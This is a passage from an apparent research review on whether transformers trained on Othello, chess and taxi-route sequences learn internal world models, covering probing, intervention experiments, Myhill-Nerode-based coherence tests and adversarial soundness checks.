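The opposing argument is that the rules the model has learned are not exact. A person who knows how flipping works can apply it to an arrangement they have never seen, but the A4 neuron can't, because its rule summarizes what usually happens in column 4 of random games, and the network has to learn column 5 separately. With 25 million parameters, the model has room for many such summaries. They can cancel out each other's errors in ordinary games, but nothing guarantees that they will in a position where several of them fail together. On this view, the model has a good estimate of the board but does not track it.

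The two sides disagree more about what "genuine" means than about Othello-GPT, but whether the model relies on rules that fit common situations is a factual question. If it does, its mistakes should cluster in rare situations. The 2024 group proposed checking whether the illegal moves it predicts come from unusual positions. Maar, Singh and colleagues and Zhang do not report such a test. The closest evidence is Liu and colleagues' odd-or-even experiment, where errors did cluster at rare counts, but that experiment used a different network and a much simpler task.

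Almost any trained network does worse on rare inputs, so a better test would compare two kinds of unfamiliar position. In the first, every line of discs around the latest move is of a common type, and only the combination is new. In the second, at least one line is of a type that is rare in training, such as an edge along which a single move flips six discs. The positions should also match in how many flips depend on earlier flips, because an eight-layer network may struggle with long chains of them whichever method it uses. A model built from local rules should do well on the first kind and worse on the second, while a model with a general rule for flips should do about equally well on both.

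## Has the model learned the layout of the board and the rules of the game?

Whatever method Othello-GPT uses to compute flips, it needs some record of which squares lie in a line, and its input doesn't provide one. Probe accuracy doesn't show whether the model has learned these relations, because every square has its own probe. Randomly renaming the squares and retraining the probes would leave all 64 accuracies unchanged.

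The layout must affect the model's weights somewhere, since the model predicts legal moves and has neurons like the one for A4, which pushes B4, C4 and D4 together. But the weights could hold just a long list of unrelated facts about which squares go together. A stronger claim is that the layout also shapes how the model stores the board, so that the directions for neighbouring squares resemble each other. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that an ordinary program would not need this resemblance, because it could store adjacent squares at distant memory addresses and calculate neighbours from their row and column numbers.

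### A grid among the probe directions

The grid that Li and colleagues saw in their probes' weights was clearer for the trained networks than for the untrained one. Beckmann and Queloz repeated the analysis with the linear probes of Nanda and colleagues. They projected the probe directions onto a plane using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Adjacent squares appeared next to each other, and the rows and columns formed rough lines. They use the term "argument from isomorphism" for the inference from this grid to a real representation of the board.

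A more mundane explanation is that the contents of neighbouring squares are correlated. Play spreads outwards from the centre, so adjacent squares tend to fill at similar times, and a single move often gives a run of discs the same colour. A linear probe for C4 can therefore improve its guesses by using some evidence about C5, which makes its direction more similar to the C5 probe's. If every probe does this, the directions can form a map even when the model stores the squares in unrelated directions.

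The untrained network had learned nothing but still showed a jumbled grid, which suggests that something like this happens. Li and colleagues themselves suggest that the shape may reflect correlations between neighbouring squares. Beckmann and Queloz mention the problem in a footnote and say there that they did not test whether the model relies on the grid.

### A control for co-occurrence

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* describes a probe that makes it possible to measure how much of the map comes from co-occurrence. In place of the linear probe's 192 separate directions, this probe has one vector *r*<sub>s</sub> for each square and one vector *f*<sub>c</sub> for each kind of contents (mine, theirs or empty). A learned linear map turns the activation vector *x* into a matrix *B*(*x*), and the score for contents *c* on square *s* is

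score(*s*, *c*) = *r*<sub>s</sub><sup>T</sup> *B*(*x*) *f*<sub>c</sub>

If the square vectors have 64 numbers each, every square can have its own dimension, and the probe is only a rewritten linear probe. Lee and colleagues therefore used 52 numbers, which forces the squares to share dimensions. The probe still classified 99% of squares correctly, with about 58% as many parameters as the linear probe. When they compressed the linear probe to the same size, its accuracy fell to 85%. They take this as a sign of structure that simple compression misses. However, they compressed the linear probe after training it, while the new probe could adapt to its smaller size during training.

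The control replaced Othello-GPT's activations with artificial ones. Each combination of a square and its contents got a random vector, and the activation for a board was the sum of the vectors for its 64 squares. The boards came from real games, so the contents of neighbouring squares were correlated as usual, but the vectors themselves contained no information about the layout. A second version of the control also used random boards.

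They then compared every pair of square vectors and calculated how much of the variation in similarity depends only on how many rows and columns separate the two squares. This share was 54% for Othello-GPT, 24% for real boards in the random code, and 3% for random boards, which is about what chance would give with 2,016 pairs and 63 possible separations. For Othello-GPT, roughly 60% of the squares with the most similar vectors were neighbours on the board.

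So co-occurrence alone produces a map, but a fainter one than Othello-GPT's. The probe therefore probably didn't create the whole map from correlations between squares. The network could still have created it from the same correlations during training, by using overlapping directions to represent squares that often share a colour. Baldwin's edit to A1, which also changed the reading for B2, would fit this explanation.

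The artificial activations also encode only the current board. Real ones carry information about recent moves, flips and legal moves, all of which involve neighbouring squares. A stronger control would add random vectors for the facts in Garg's placement summary and measure how much of the difference between 24% and 54% remained.

Lee and colleagues also used their probe to edit the board, by swapping a square's contents vector and leaving its square vector unchanged. The model's predicted moves then matched the edited board almost perfectly, even after edits to several squares. This confirms that the model uses the contents of the squares, but it doesn't test whether the model uses the similarity between neighbours, and Lee and colleagues don't claim that it does.

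### Agreement between models

Yuan and Søgaard cite the close match between their models as evidence that the models learned the board. After a supervised alignment, the similarity on synthetic games was 74% to 93%, depending on the pair of models. But they had trained each of these models on only 20,000 games, and 24% to 38% of the models' top predictions on synthetic games were illegal. Models that make illegal predictions this often can evidently still match each other closely, so a close match is poor evidence that any of them represents the board correctly. The alignment also compares whole activation vectors from the same point in a game, which doesn't test whether the directions for neighbouring squares are alike.

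A different comparison in the same work concerns single squares. In the positions shown, the square with the vector most similar to the predicted move's was next to that move on the board. Language models tend to give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, and adjacent squares become playable in similar situations, so co-occurrence would also predict this result. One of the seven models, BART, often predicted adjacent squares and made many illegal moves as a result, especially after training on little data.

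### The same squares under other names and rules

It is hard to separate layout from co-occurrence while every game follows the same rules. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, changed the rules. They trained eight-layer networks of the same width as Othello-GPT on ordinary Othello and three variants:

- NoMidFlip has the same starting position and the same test for a legal move, but a move flips only the two outermost discs in a run of outflanked discs.
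- DelFlank starts from a more spread-out position and allows a move next to any of the player's own discs. Outflanked discs disappear instead of changing colour.
- Iago is ordinary Othello with the tokens for the squares scrambled.

Some networks trained on 20 million random games of one type, and others trained on 40 million, split evenly between two types. All of them scored above 0.98 at predicting moves, on a scale where 0 is uniform guessing and 1 is a perfect match to the correct probabilities.

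Cosine similarity measures how closely the linear probe's directions for one game match those for another (1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles). In the networks that had learned two games, it was about 0.95 for Othello and NoMidFlip in the early and late layers, and about 0.67 for Othello and DelFlank. For Othello and Iago it was 0.03, no higher than for random directions.

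They then looked for the rotation that best lined up one set of directions with the other. A rotation preserves the angles between directions, so a close fit means that the squares have the same arrangement in both games. For Iago, the similarity rose to 0.98, against a baseline of 0.68 for random directions after the same procedure. The baseline is this high because a rotation in 512 dimensions can be adjusted in so many ways that it fits 192 unrelated directions fairly well.

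A single rotation, fitted to activations from all layers, also changed the model's predictions. When it was applied to the network's activations on an Othello game, at any layer except the last, the network predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly.

This is good evidence that the arrangement does not depend on the names of the squares, but it does little to distinguish layout from co-occurrence. Scrambling the names leaves all the statistics of the game intact. If C4 and C5 often share a colour in Othello, their renamed counterparts share a colour just as often in Iago, so a network that arranged the squares purely by co-occurrence would also score 0.98.

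DelFlank is more informative here because it changes how the contents of squares are related without moving the squares. After rotation, its similarity to Othello was above 0.90 in most layers. But every DelFlank move must be next to one of the player's own discs, so neighbouring squares still co-occur.

Chawla and colleagues also added the Othello probe's direction for, say, "mine on C4" while the network was processing a DelFlank game. This changed the predicted moves nearly as well as adding the DelFlank probe's own direction. They edited all eight layers at once, which they note may be stronger than necessary. The result suggests that the network reuses much the same record of the board for both games. It doesn't rule out a contribution from placement, because which player placed a piece on each square means the same thing in every variant.

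### One list of moves, two boards

Tests of whether a model has learned the flip rule usually compare different lists of moves. Cao and colleagues, for instance, compared two legal moves from each of 1,000 positions, one that flips exactly one disc and one that leaves that disc alone. After the sixth layer, the probe's reading of the disc differed by about 14 logits between the two moves, so the odds of "mine" against "theirs" changed by a factor of roughly a million. The model clearly registers these flips, but a rough rule based on the new disc and its neighbours could also detect them, especially when only one disc flips.

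Changing the flip rule allows a stronger test, because the list of moves can stay the same while the board changes. In the game C5, C6, C7, C4, E3, C8, the first five moves produce the same board in Othello and NoMidFlip, with black discs on C5, C6 and C7 beside a white disc on C4. White's move to C8 then outflanks the three black discs. All three turn white in Othello, but only C5 and C7 do in NoMidFlip.

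| After C5, C6, C7, C4, E3, C8 | Othello | NoMidFlip |
|---|---|---|
| Disc on C6 | White | Black |
| Black can play B7 | Yes | No |
| Black can play C3 | No | Yes |

*B7 is legal in Othello because it traps C6 and D5 against the black disc on E4. C3 is legal in NoMidFlip because it traps C4 and C5 against C6.*

Both columns have the same moves, made by the same players in the same order. A fixed rule that uses only who played where and when must therefore give C6 the same colour in both games, so it is wrong in one of them. A predictor fitted separately to each game could still do better by using how often discs in the middle of a run flip, which is less often in NoMidFlip. The two boards agree on most squares, so the test has to score only the squares where they differ.

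The cleanest experiment would give the same lists to a network that had learned only Othello and one that had learned only NoMidFlip, and check whether each represents the board of its own game. One could also train a probe on the Othello network to read the NoMidFlip board. If the probe read that board as accurately as one trained to read the Othello board, it might be computing the board on its own or using facts common to both games. Chawla and colleagues trained the necessary networks and found that linear probes read each game's board accurately, but they do not report either comparison.

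They did use such lists with networks that had learned two games. When a list is legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip, the best prediction divides the probability between the moves each game allows, weighted by how likely each game is. The network therefore needs information about both boards. On the squares where the boards differ, the NoMidFlip probe was most accurate at the fifth layer and became less accurate as the game went on. There is no score for the recency or placement shortcuts on these squares, so it is unclear how much more accurate the probe is than the shortcuts on the squares that matter most.

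The probe directions for a square also differed more between the two games when the rules disagreed about that square more often. By the last layer, the frequency of disagreement explained 95% of the variation (R² = 0.95). Part of this could come from the probes, since probes trained on different labels will differ most where the labels do. That is unlikely to explain all of it, because R² was only 0.35 at the fifth layer and rose sharply to 0.73 at the sixth.

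Further experiments traced how the network handles the conflict. The fourth layer's MLP writes a signal that separates the two possible colours on squares where the games disagree, and writes almost nothing on other squares. One attention head in the fifth layer then passes on information about which game is being played. The experiments pushed this circuit towards one game or the other before any move had shown which was being played, and measured the probability of moves that are legal in only one of them. Pushing one way raised Othello's share of that probability from 48% to 68%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 1%. Doing the same to another head in the fifth layer had no effect.

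In a simpler version of the experiment, adding a single direction for "NoMidFlip rather than Othello" at the fifth layer made the network predict more NoMidFlip moves. But the NoMidFlip board that the probe read hardly changed, even on the squares where the two games' boards differ. So when two sets of rules compete, something besides the board read by the probe affects the predicted moves.

The DelFlank results are clearer evidence that the probe doesn't compute the board from the list of moves by itself. A random DelFlank game almost never remains a legal Othello game beyond about 12 moves, so a longer list that is legal in both games is far more likely to come from Othello. On such lists, the Othello probe was about 99% accurate at the fifth layer and the DelFlank probe only 67%, although the list determines both boards equally well. The DelFlank probe was trained on ordinary DelFlank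 games, so unfamiliar lists may explain some of its errors. But pushing the activations towards DelFlank at the second layer raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77% with the same probe and lists, so at least part of the gap came from the network.

Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once and used only linear probes, so the details of the circuit may differ in another training run.

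### What happens after an illegal move

A model that has learned the rules might also respond differently to moves that break them. Cao and colleagues distinguish three kinds of illegal move: a disc on an occupied square, a disc on an empty square that outflanks nothing, and a move that would be legal only for the other player. They took positions from 800 random games, replaced the next move with an illegal one, and trained linear probes on the activations at that move. The legal and illegal versions had the same earlier moves, so a probe could not succeed by recognising the position.

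The probe that separated legal from illegal moves had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning it scored a random illegal move above a random legal one 94% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A second probe, which also had to name the kind of violation, was right 78% of the time, against 25% for guessing. It was worst at recognising moves to occupied squares, which is surprising because any such move repeats an earlier token and would be easy to find by searching the list of moves.

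These probes learn from labelled examples, so they could pick up a difference that has no role in the model. A measure that needs no examples of illegal moves is the distance between the activations at successive moves:

*d*<sub>t</sub> = ‖*x*<sub>t</sub> − *x*<sub>t−1</sub>‖

Cao and colleagues compared this step length with its usual value at the same point in legal games. Illegal moves tended to be followed by shorter steps. A score based on the four steps starting at the suspect move and the four before it had an AUROC of about 0.68. The AUROC was 0.76 for moves that outflank nothing and 0.60 for moves to occupied squares. Measuring the steps in sparse autoencoder features raised the overall AUROC to about 0.75 for the best of eight designs.

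The score separates illegal moves from legal ones, but only weakly. At the best threshold for the ordinary activations, it flags 66% of illegal moves but also 32% of legal ones. Only about 0.2% of the moves in the model's own games are illegal, so at these rates more than 99% of the flagged moves would be legal.

The signal could reflect unfamiliarity rather than a broken rule, because the training games contain no illegal moves and a network may respond oddly to any kind of input absent from its training data. The novelty of the exact sequence is not enough to explain the result, since most legal sequences of twenty moves are also new to the model. Comparing two legal moves from the same position gave an AUROC close to 0.5, but both moves are of a familiar kind, so this control cannot separate the effect of breaking a rule from the effect of an unfamiliar type of move.

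The step length might also measure how much of the board changes. A legal move always flips at least one disc, while a move that outflanks nothing flips none and leaves the model less to update. If so, a move to an occupied square should be especially easy to detect, because it doesn't add a disc either, yet the score for those moves was lower. Comparing illegal moves with legal moves that flip only one disc would test this more directly.

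The model trained on championship games can be used to test whether the measure only detects unfamiliar moves. Some legal moves are so bad that strong players almost never make them, so they are rare in the training games. If these blunders shortened the steps as much as illegal moves do, the measure would not be evidence that the model had learned the rules.

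## Does the model treat two games that reach the same board as the same position?

A model that tracks the board should treat the openings D6 C6 C5 and C5 C6 D6 alike, because both lead to the same position. This applies to whole continuations as well as the next move, since the legal moves depend only on the board and whose turn it is.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built two tests on this idea. They argue that the usual measure, how often a model's top prediction is legal, can miss serious faults.

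### A model that ignores the board

Their example is a simplified Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A move is legal if its column has room, so the state of the game is just the number of discs in each column.

A model that gives every column a probability of 1/7 on every turn has no information about the board, but it can be wrong only when at least one column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, each holds between 0 and 1,000 discs. The share of states without a full column is then (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, so the model looks almost perfect by the usual measure.

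Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the whole game if it allows exactly the legal moves after every possible sequence of moves, but this guarantee doesn't extend to a model with a nearly perfect score on legal moves.

Legal moves are harder to guess in Othello than in this example, because most empty squares are usually illegal and the legal ones depend on the colours of the discs. A model that ignored the board would soon pick an illegal move. But a model with only rough information about the board could still pick a legal move nearly every time, since it needs to find only one.

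### From single moves to whole continuations

Two Connect Four boards without full columns have the same legal next moves. They also share many longer continuations, and their legal moves differ only once a column fills up on one board before the other. In one pair of boards that Vafa and colleagues show, a sequence of four moves distinguishes the boards, but about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves do not.

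Their tests draw on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from formal language theory. In plain words, two histories lead to the same state if and only if exactly the same continuations are legal after both.

To apply this to a model, one has to decide which continuations the model allows. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every move in it a probability above a threshold, normally 1%. They then run two tests:

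- **Compression:** Take two move lists that lead to the same state. Sample 30 continuations from the model after the first list, and check that the model also accepts them after the second. One rejected move in any of the 30 fails the pair. The score is the share of pairs that pass.
- **Distinction:** Take two move lists that lead to different states, and check whether the model accepts and rejects the continuations that separate them.

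The distinction test has two scores. Let *D* be the set of continuations that are legal in the first state but not in the second, and *B* the shortest of these, which stop at the first move that separates the states. *D*<sub>m</sub> and *B*<sub>m</sub> are the same sets according to the model. Then

recall = |*B* ∩ *D*<sub>m</sub>| / |*B*|

precision = |*B*<sub>m</sub> ∩ *D*| / |*B*<sub>m</sub>|

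Recall is the share of real differences that the model's predictions reflect, and precision is the share of differences in its predictions that are real. The Connect Four model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 passes every compression test because its predictions are the same after every history, but its recall is zero.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues first applied the tests to street navigation. They matched the pickup and drop-off points of Manhattan taxi rides to a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and the compass direction of every step between them, such as N or SE. The model never receives coordinates or a map.

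The ride data do not include the routes that drivers took, so Vafa and colleagues generated three sets of routes and trained a transformer on each. The first set has 2.9 million shortest paths. The second has 31 million shortest paths, with random delays added to the streets to imitate traffic. The third has 91 million random walks, which do not use the real pickup and drop-off points.

| Training routes | Legal top predictions | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
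|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with delays | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

*Results of Vafa and colleagues for the taxi models. The probe is linear and reads the last layer.*

The shortest-path model found a shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination, and a linear probe could usually read the taxi's location from its activations. But in nine out of ten cases where two routes led to the same intersection, the model accepted a continuation after one route and rejected it after the other. The random-walk model separated different states almost perfectly but still failed this compression test on half of the pairs.

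Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. They sampled 6,400 routes and drew real streets where they could, adding a false street only where a route would otherwise have been impossible. The random-walk model's map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers. As a control, they randomly changed directions in correct routes at the same error rate as the model. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors are not random.

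Detours caused the clearest failures. At each step, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the model's choice with another legal direction from which the destination could still be reached. With a 1% chance of a detour per step, the shortest-path model completed 69% of its routes, compared with 99% without detours. It completed 8% when the chance was 10%, and none when it was 50%. The average ride in its training data has about 38 steps, and at a 1% detour rate, roughly 68% of rides that long would have no detour. That is close to the 69% the model completed, so almost any detour seems to have been enough to make it fail. The random-walk model still completed 97% of its routes at a detour rate of 50%, and 74% at 75%.

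The shortest-path model's training data contained no detours. The training sets also differ in size, but the model trained on delays had ten times as many routes as the shortest-path model and did no better on compression or detours. This suggests that the variety of routes matters more than their number here.

### The two Othello models

Vafa and colleagues then tested the two networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on random legal games and one on championship games.

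| Measure | Random games | Championship games |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal top predictions | 0.01% | 5.17% |
| Squares read correctly, linear probe | 79.6% | 76.4% |
| Squares read correctly, nonlinear probe | 98.3% | 90.6% |
| Compression | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Distinction precision | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Distinction recall | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Games still legal with 1% random detours | 99% | 66% |
| Games still legal with 10% random detours | 97% | 5% |

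*The first three rows are results of Li and colleagues, with black, white and empty as labels. The others are results of Vafa and colleagues.*

The linear probes show almost nothing of how differently the two models behave, though the nonlinear probes show some of it. The nonlinear probe's error rate is 9.4% for the championship model, or about six wrong squares per board, and 1.7% for the other model, or about one. If the championship model's record of the board is wrong in six places, and the errors depend on the order of the moves, we should expect the model to fail the compression test. Still, knowing that a probe gets nine squares in ten right isn't enough to predict a compression score of zero.

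The detour results confirm that the championship model is weak. A game has about 60 moves, so if each move has a 1% chance of being a detour, about 55% of games have none. If all of those games stayed legal, only about a quarter of the games with a detour did.

The model trained on random games passes a demanding compression test, in which each pair requires agreement over 30 continuations that run to the end of the game. The boards are less varied, because Vafa and colleagues simulated 1,000 random games and used only boards that at least two games reached, which almost certainly come from the opening. As the continuation gets longer, the two move lists also share more of their recent moves, so a model that relied on recent moves would increasingly give the same predictions for both. The distinction test makes up for this overlap by requiring a model to respond differently to the same continuation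 depending on what came before it, and this model does so nearly every time.

### Does the threshold create the failures?

The 1% threshold suits a model trained on random games. If a position has ten legal moves, the model should give each a probability of about 10% and every illegal move almost zero, so small differences between two predictions rarely change which moves are above the threshold.

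A model that imitates strong players also has to give low probabilities to bad moves, which puts many legal moves close to the 1% threshold. Thirty continuations of 50 moves contain 1,500 predictions, so if each had only a 0.2% chance of falling below the threshold after the second move list, just 5% of pairs would pass. The championship model's compression score of zero therefore doesn't mean that its predictions after the two lists are wholly different. The order of the moves might even be useful to such a model, because it could hint at which opening a player had studied.

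The championship model's recall of 0.27 is hard to interpret because the Othello test uses random legal continuations, which include moves that strong players almost never make. A perfect imitator of strong players would reject many of these moves, and the test would count each rejection as a missed difference. However, the detour results don't depend on the threshold, so the model's weakness cannot come entirely from the threshold.

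For the taxi models, Vafa and colleagues repeated the tests with other thresholds on a smaller sample:

| Threshold | Random walks, compression | Random walks, recall | Shortest paths, compression | Shortest paths, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

They conclude that every model is incoherent at every threshold. That is convincing for the shortest-path model, whose recall never exceeds 0.29. For the random-walk model, the size of the failure depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.01%, the random-walk model passes 79% of compression pairs and still detects 97% of real differences, a much milder failure than you would expect from the headline score of 0.50.

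### Losing one's place on a correct map

These tests measure a model's output. A pass is informative whatever happens inside the network, but a failure has several possible causes. The model may have no consistent record of the state, or it may have one but lose it later or use it badly.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) tested this on the random-walk taxi model. They averaged its activations at each intersection, then located the taxi on new rides by finding the closest average. After the 18th of the model's 48 layers, this gave the right intersection 99.7% of the time. To check that the model uses this record, they changed the recorded position to an intersection one step from the destination. The model then chose the step that reaches the destination from there in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection.

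They then inspected 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the activations after both routes identified the correct, shared intersection. The model had therefore represented the taxi's location correctly when the two routes met, and the failures arose later, during the continuations. This fits a result from the original study, where the random-walk model's compression score was 100% when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next step after the two routes.

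Beckmann and colleagues tested their explanation by keeping the routes fixed and moving the destination farther away, which lengthens the continuations. Compression fell from 0.98 for the nearest destinations to 0.17 for the farthest, although the right intersection could still be identified from both routes in 419 of 420 cases. The rate of illegal steps rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand. Long rides that are still far from their destination are rare in the training data, and the signal for the current intersection gets weaker in them. The directions for more than 4,500 intersections lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so they overlap, and a weak signal lets a wrong intersection influence the next step.

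This also offers another explanation for the strange map. Vafa and colleagues used independent random errors in their control, but a model that confuses particular intersections makes systematic errors. Those could produce an incoherent map even if the model's internal record of the streets were accurate.

The model sometimes has the wrong position, rather than always having the right one and reading it out badly. When continuations in the compression test went wrong, the model had lost its place in about 64% of cases, with a wrong intersection having the strongest signal. In another 22%, the right intersection had the strongest signal, but weaker signals for others promoted an illegal step. Strengthening the correct position after every step raised compression from 0.52 to 0.69, a clear improvement but still far from perfect. Vafa and colleagues were right at least that the model is unreliable,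 because it gets lost on long routes even if its map is good.

The defence does not extend to the models trained on shortest paths. By the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify (at least 90% of the time) only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the model with delays, compared with 99.6% in the random-walk model. This is hard to reconcile with the 91% and 92% that the linear probes of Vafa and colleagues achieved. The two studies used different readers and layers, which may explain some of the gap. A fitted probe could also have used a shortcut, since knowing the destination and the number of steps considerably narrows down where a taxi on the shortest route could be.

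Training changes can reduce these failures. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports higher compression scores on the taxi task when a model learns to predict several future steps at once. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also reran the taxi tests, with origin-destination pairs chosen so that errors would be more likely to come from the model's map than from trouble with long-range planning.

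### Grouping boards by their legal moves

A model could pass these tests on its original task and still make little use of the board when it learns something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by retraining networks on many tiny, artificial tasks. The idea is that how a network generalises from a few examples shows which situations it treats as alike.

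In one Othello test, researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, so that move lists reaching the same board always had the same label. They retrained a copy of the network on 100 labelled examples and recorded its answers on other move lists. They did this 100 times with new random labels and calculated two scores. The first is high if the network gives the same answer to different move lists that reach the same board. The second is high if its answers to different boards vary independently from one set of labels to the next. For both, 0 is an uninformative result and 1 is perfect. The scores depend only on whether two boards are equal, so the researchers didn't have to choose how to label the squares.

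The top prediction of Vafa and colleagues' Othello transformer is a legal move 99.9% of the time. After retraining on tiny tasks, the model scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for separating different ones. An untrained transformer trained on the same tasks scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict Othello moves therefore made the network more likely to confuse different boards and no better at recognising equal ones.

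The network was especially likely to confuse boards with the same legal moves. Its score for separating boards was 0.46 on such pairs and 0.63 on pairs with different legal moves. All four of the other network designs tested showed the same pattern. When a network retrained to output the whole board produced a wrong one, that board's legal moves often matched those of the true board. The paper concludes that these networks often recover just enough of the board to work out which moves are legal next.

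This is stronger evidence about what a network carries over to a new task than about what it represents. The edits described earlier show that Othello-GPT uses the board in its middle layers and has turned it into a list of legal moves by the last ones. Retraining on a hundred examples may simply use whatever is most prominent in those last layers. Boards with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common, so a network that grouped boards by overall resemblance would confuse them too. The taxi model shows that a network can group positions by legal moves and also keep a detailed record of them. Beckmann and colleagues found that intersections with the same legal steps have similar directions in the model, but the directions are distinct enough to identify nearly every intersection.

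The untrained network's high scores also suggest that the test may reward a shortcut. Vafa and colleagues noticed that in random games, two move lists usually reach the same board only if they contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could succeed by recording which squares are occupied. They therefore used 210 ten-move openings that all contain the same ten moves. But the test also includes the shorter sequences within these openings, which can occupy different squares, so the shortcut would still help.

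They also report that networks with better scores learn other facts about the board more easily, such as which player has more discs. They combine the two scores into a ratio and report that its correlations with accuracy on three such tasks are 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without giving the signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks gives the same sizes, but all three are negative. Networks with better ratios did worse on the new tasks, and a single untrained network accounts for most of the effect.

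Training on Othello moves raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% at judging which player has more discs, and from 86% to 97% at judging whether the top or bottom half of the board holds more of Black's discs. Legal moves alone do not determine either answer, so the network probably also carried over information about the colours of the discs.

Beckmann and colleagues' method would also help explain the championship Othello model's failure. One could take pairs of championship openings that reach the same board and compare a probe's readings after each. If the readings agreed but the predicted moves differed, the model would have a consistent representation of the board but fail to use it consistently. If the readings differed on the squares that made the predictions differ, move order would have affected the representation itself.

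## Do the findings carry over to chess, maps and language models?

Researchers have also read board positions from the activations of networks trained on chess moves. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2022), Toshniwal and colleagues trained transformers on lists of chess moves, measured how often the predicted moves were legal, and probed the activations for the position. Karvonen (2024) used similar networks and also probed for the players' skill level, as Walker and Lyons (2026) recount in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*. Toshniwal's group and Karvonen both concluded that the networks had learned a board consistent with the rules of chess. Editing experiments also support this conclusion. When Davis and colleagues altered a chess network's internal board, the network usually predicted moves that were legal in the altered position.

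Later tests found failures that these results did not show. High probe scores are also weaker evidence of world-state tracking in chess than in Othello, because the moves alone reveal more of the board.

### What a chess move gives away

Most of these networks read moves as a start square and a destination square. The move g1f3, for example, takes whatever is on g1 to f3 without naming the piece. In Othello, a move can recolour discs on squares it doesn't name, but in chess a square almost never changes unless a move names it. One can therefore work out most of the position from the last move that named each square. If that move ended on the square, the square holds one of that player's pieces. If it started there, the square is empty. If no move has named the square, it still has its original contents.

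The exceptions are castling, in which a rook moves along with the king, and en passant, in which a pawn captures another pawn without landing on its square. In the opening e2e4, e7e5, g1f3, b8c6, f1b5, a7a6, b5a4, g8f6, e1g1, White's last move is castling. If we ask only whether each square is empty or holds a white or black piece, the simple rule gets 62 of the 64 squares right. It misses the rook's move from h1 to f1.

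Identifying a piece's type takes more work. The piece on f3 came from g1, where a knight starts the game, so tracing it back one move is enough. The piece on a4 came from b5, so it must be traced back another move, to f1, where a bishop starts. The shape of a move can help, since only knights move in an L.

A record of the last move to or from each square should therefore set a much higher floor in chess than the roughly 80% that Garg measured for placement in Othello. This is an inference from the rules, not a measured score. It is also harder in chess to distinguish a shortcut from the real computation, because a program that copies the contents of the start square to the destination and then empties the start square handles every ordinary move exactly.

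### Legal in ordinary games, illegal under attack

A network is sound if its top prediction is legal after every legal sequence of moves. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for counterexamples in 24 chess networks, each with 12 layers and 86 million parameters.

They used six sets of games and trained four networks on each. One network learned to predict the next move in the usual way. Another learned to give equal probability to every legal choice of start square, and then to every legal destination, so that it would not confuse bad moves with illegal ones. The other two combined these methods with a linear board probe trained together with the network.

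Each network then played Black in 1,000 games that began with ten moves from its own training games. White always made legal moves, which Balogh and Jelasity chose in five ways:

- at random;
- by taking the legal move to which the network gave the highest probability;
- by taking the legal move to which it gave the lowest probability, as in Vafa and colleagues' detour tests;
- by taking the move that most increased the error of the board probe;
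- by looking one move ahead for the position in which the network gave the most probability to an illegal reply.

The look-ahead opponent was the strongest. It had two versions, one based on the single most probable illegal reply and the other on the total probability of all illegal replies. The table shows the second.

| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games | Failures against random moves | Failures against look-ahead |
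|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34 / 95.39% | 95.4 / 97.5% | 100.0 / 100.0% |
| 2 million random | 99.14 / 98.62% | 85.4 / 93.1% | 99.9 / 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.86 / 99.85% | 67.3 / 87.4% | 99.4 / 96.7% |
| 500,000 high-quality human | 96.40 / 96.71% | 82.3 / 99.4% | 100.0 / 100.0% |
| 8 million with a chess engine | 99.77 / 99.91% | 14.9 / 91.3% | 64.4 / 98.5% |
| 16 million human, from Lichess | 99.85 / 99.98% | 10.7 / 91.4% | 48.1 / 95.1% |

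*In each pair, the first figure is for training on the next move and the second for training on all legal moves. The networks with a joint probe are left out. A failure is a game in which the network makes an illegal move or is wrong about whether the game is over.*

The look-ahead opponent made 20 of the 24 networks fail in at least 91% of games. The other four, which learned to predict the next move in engine games or Lichess games, failed in 42% to 66% of games. None of the 24 is sound, because a single failure makes a network unsound.

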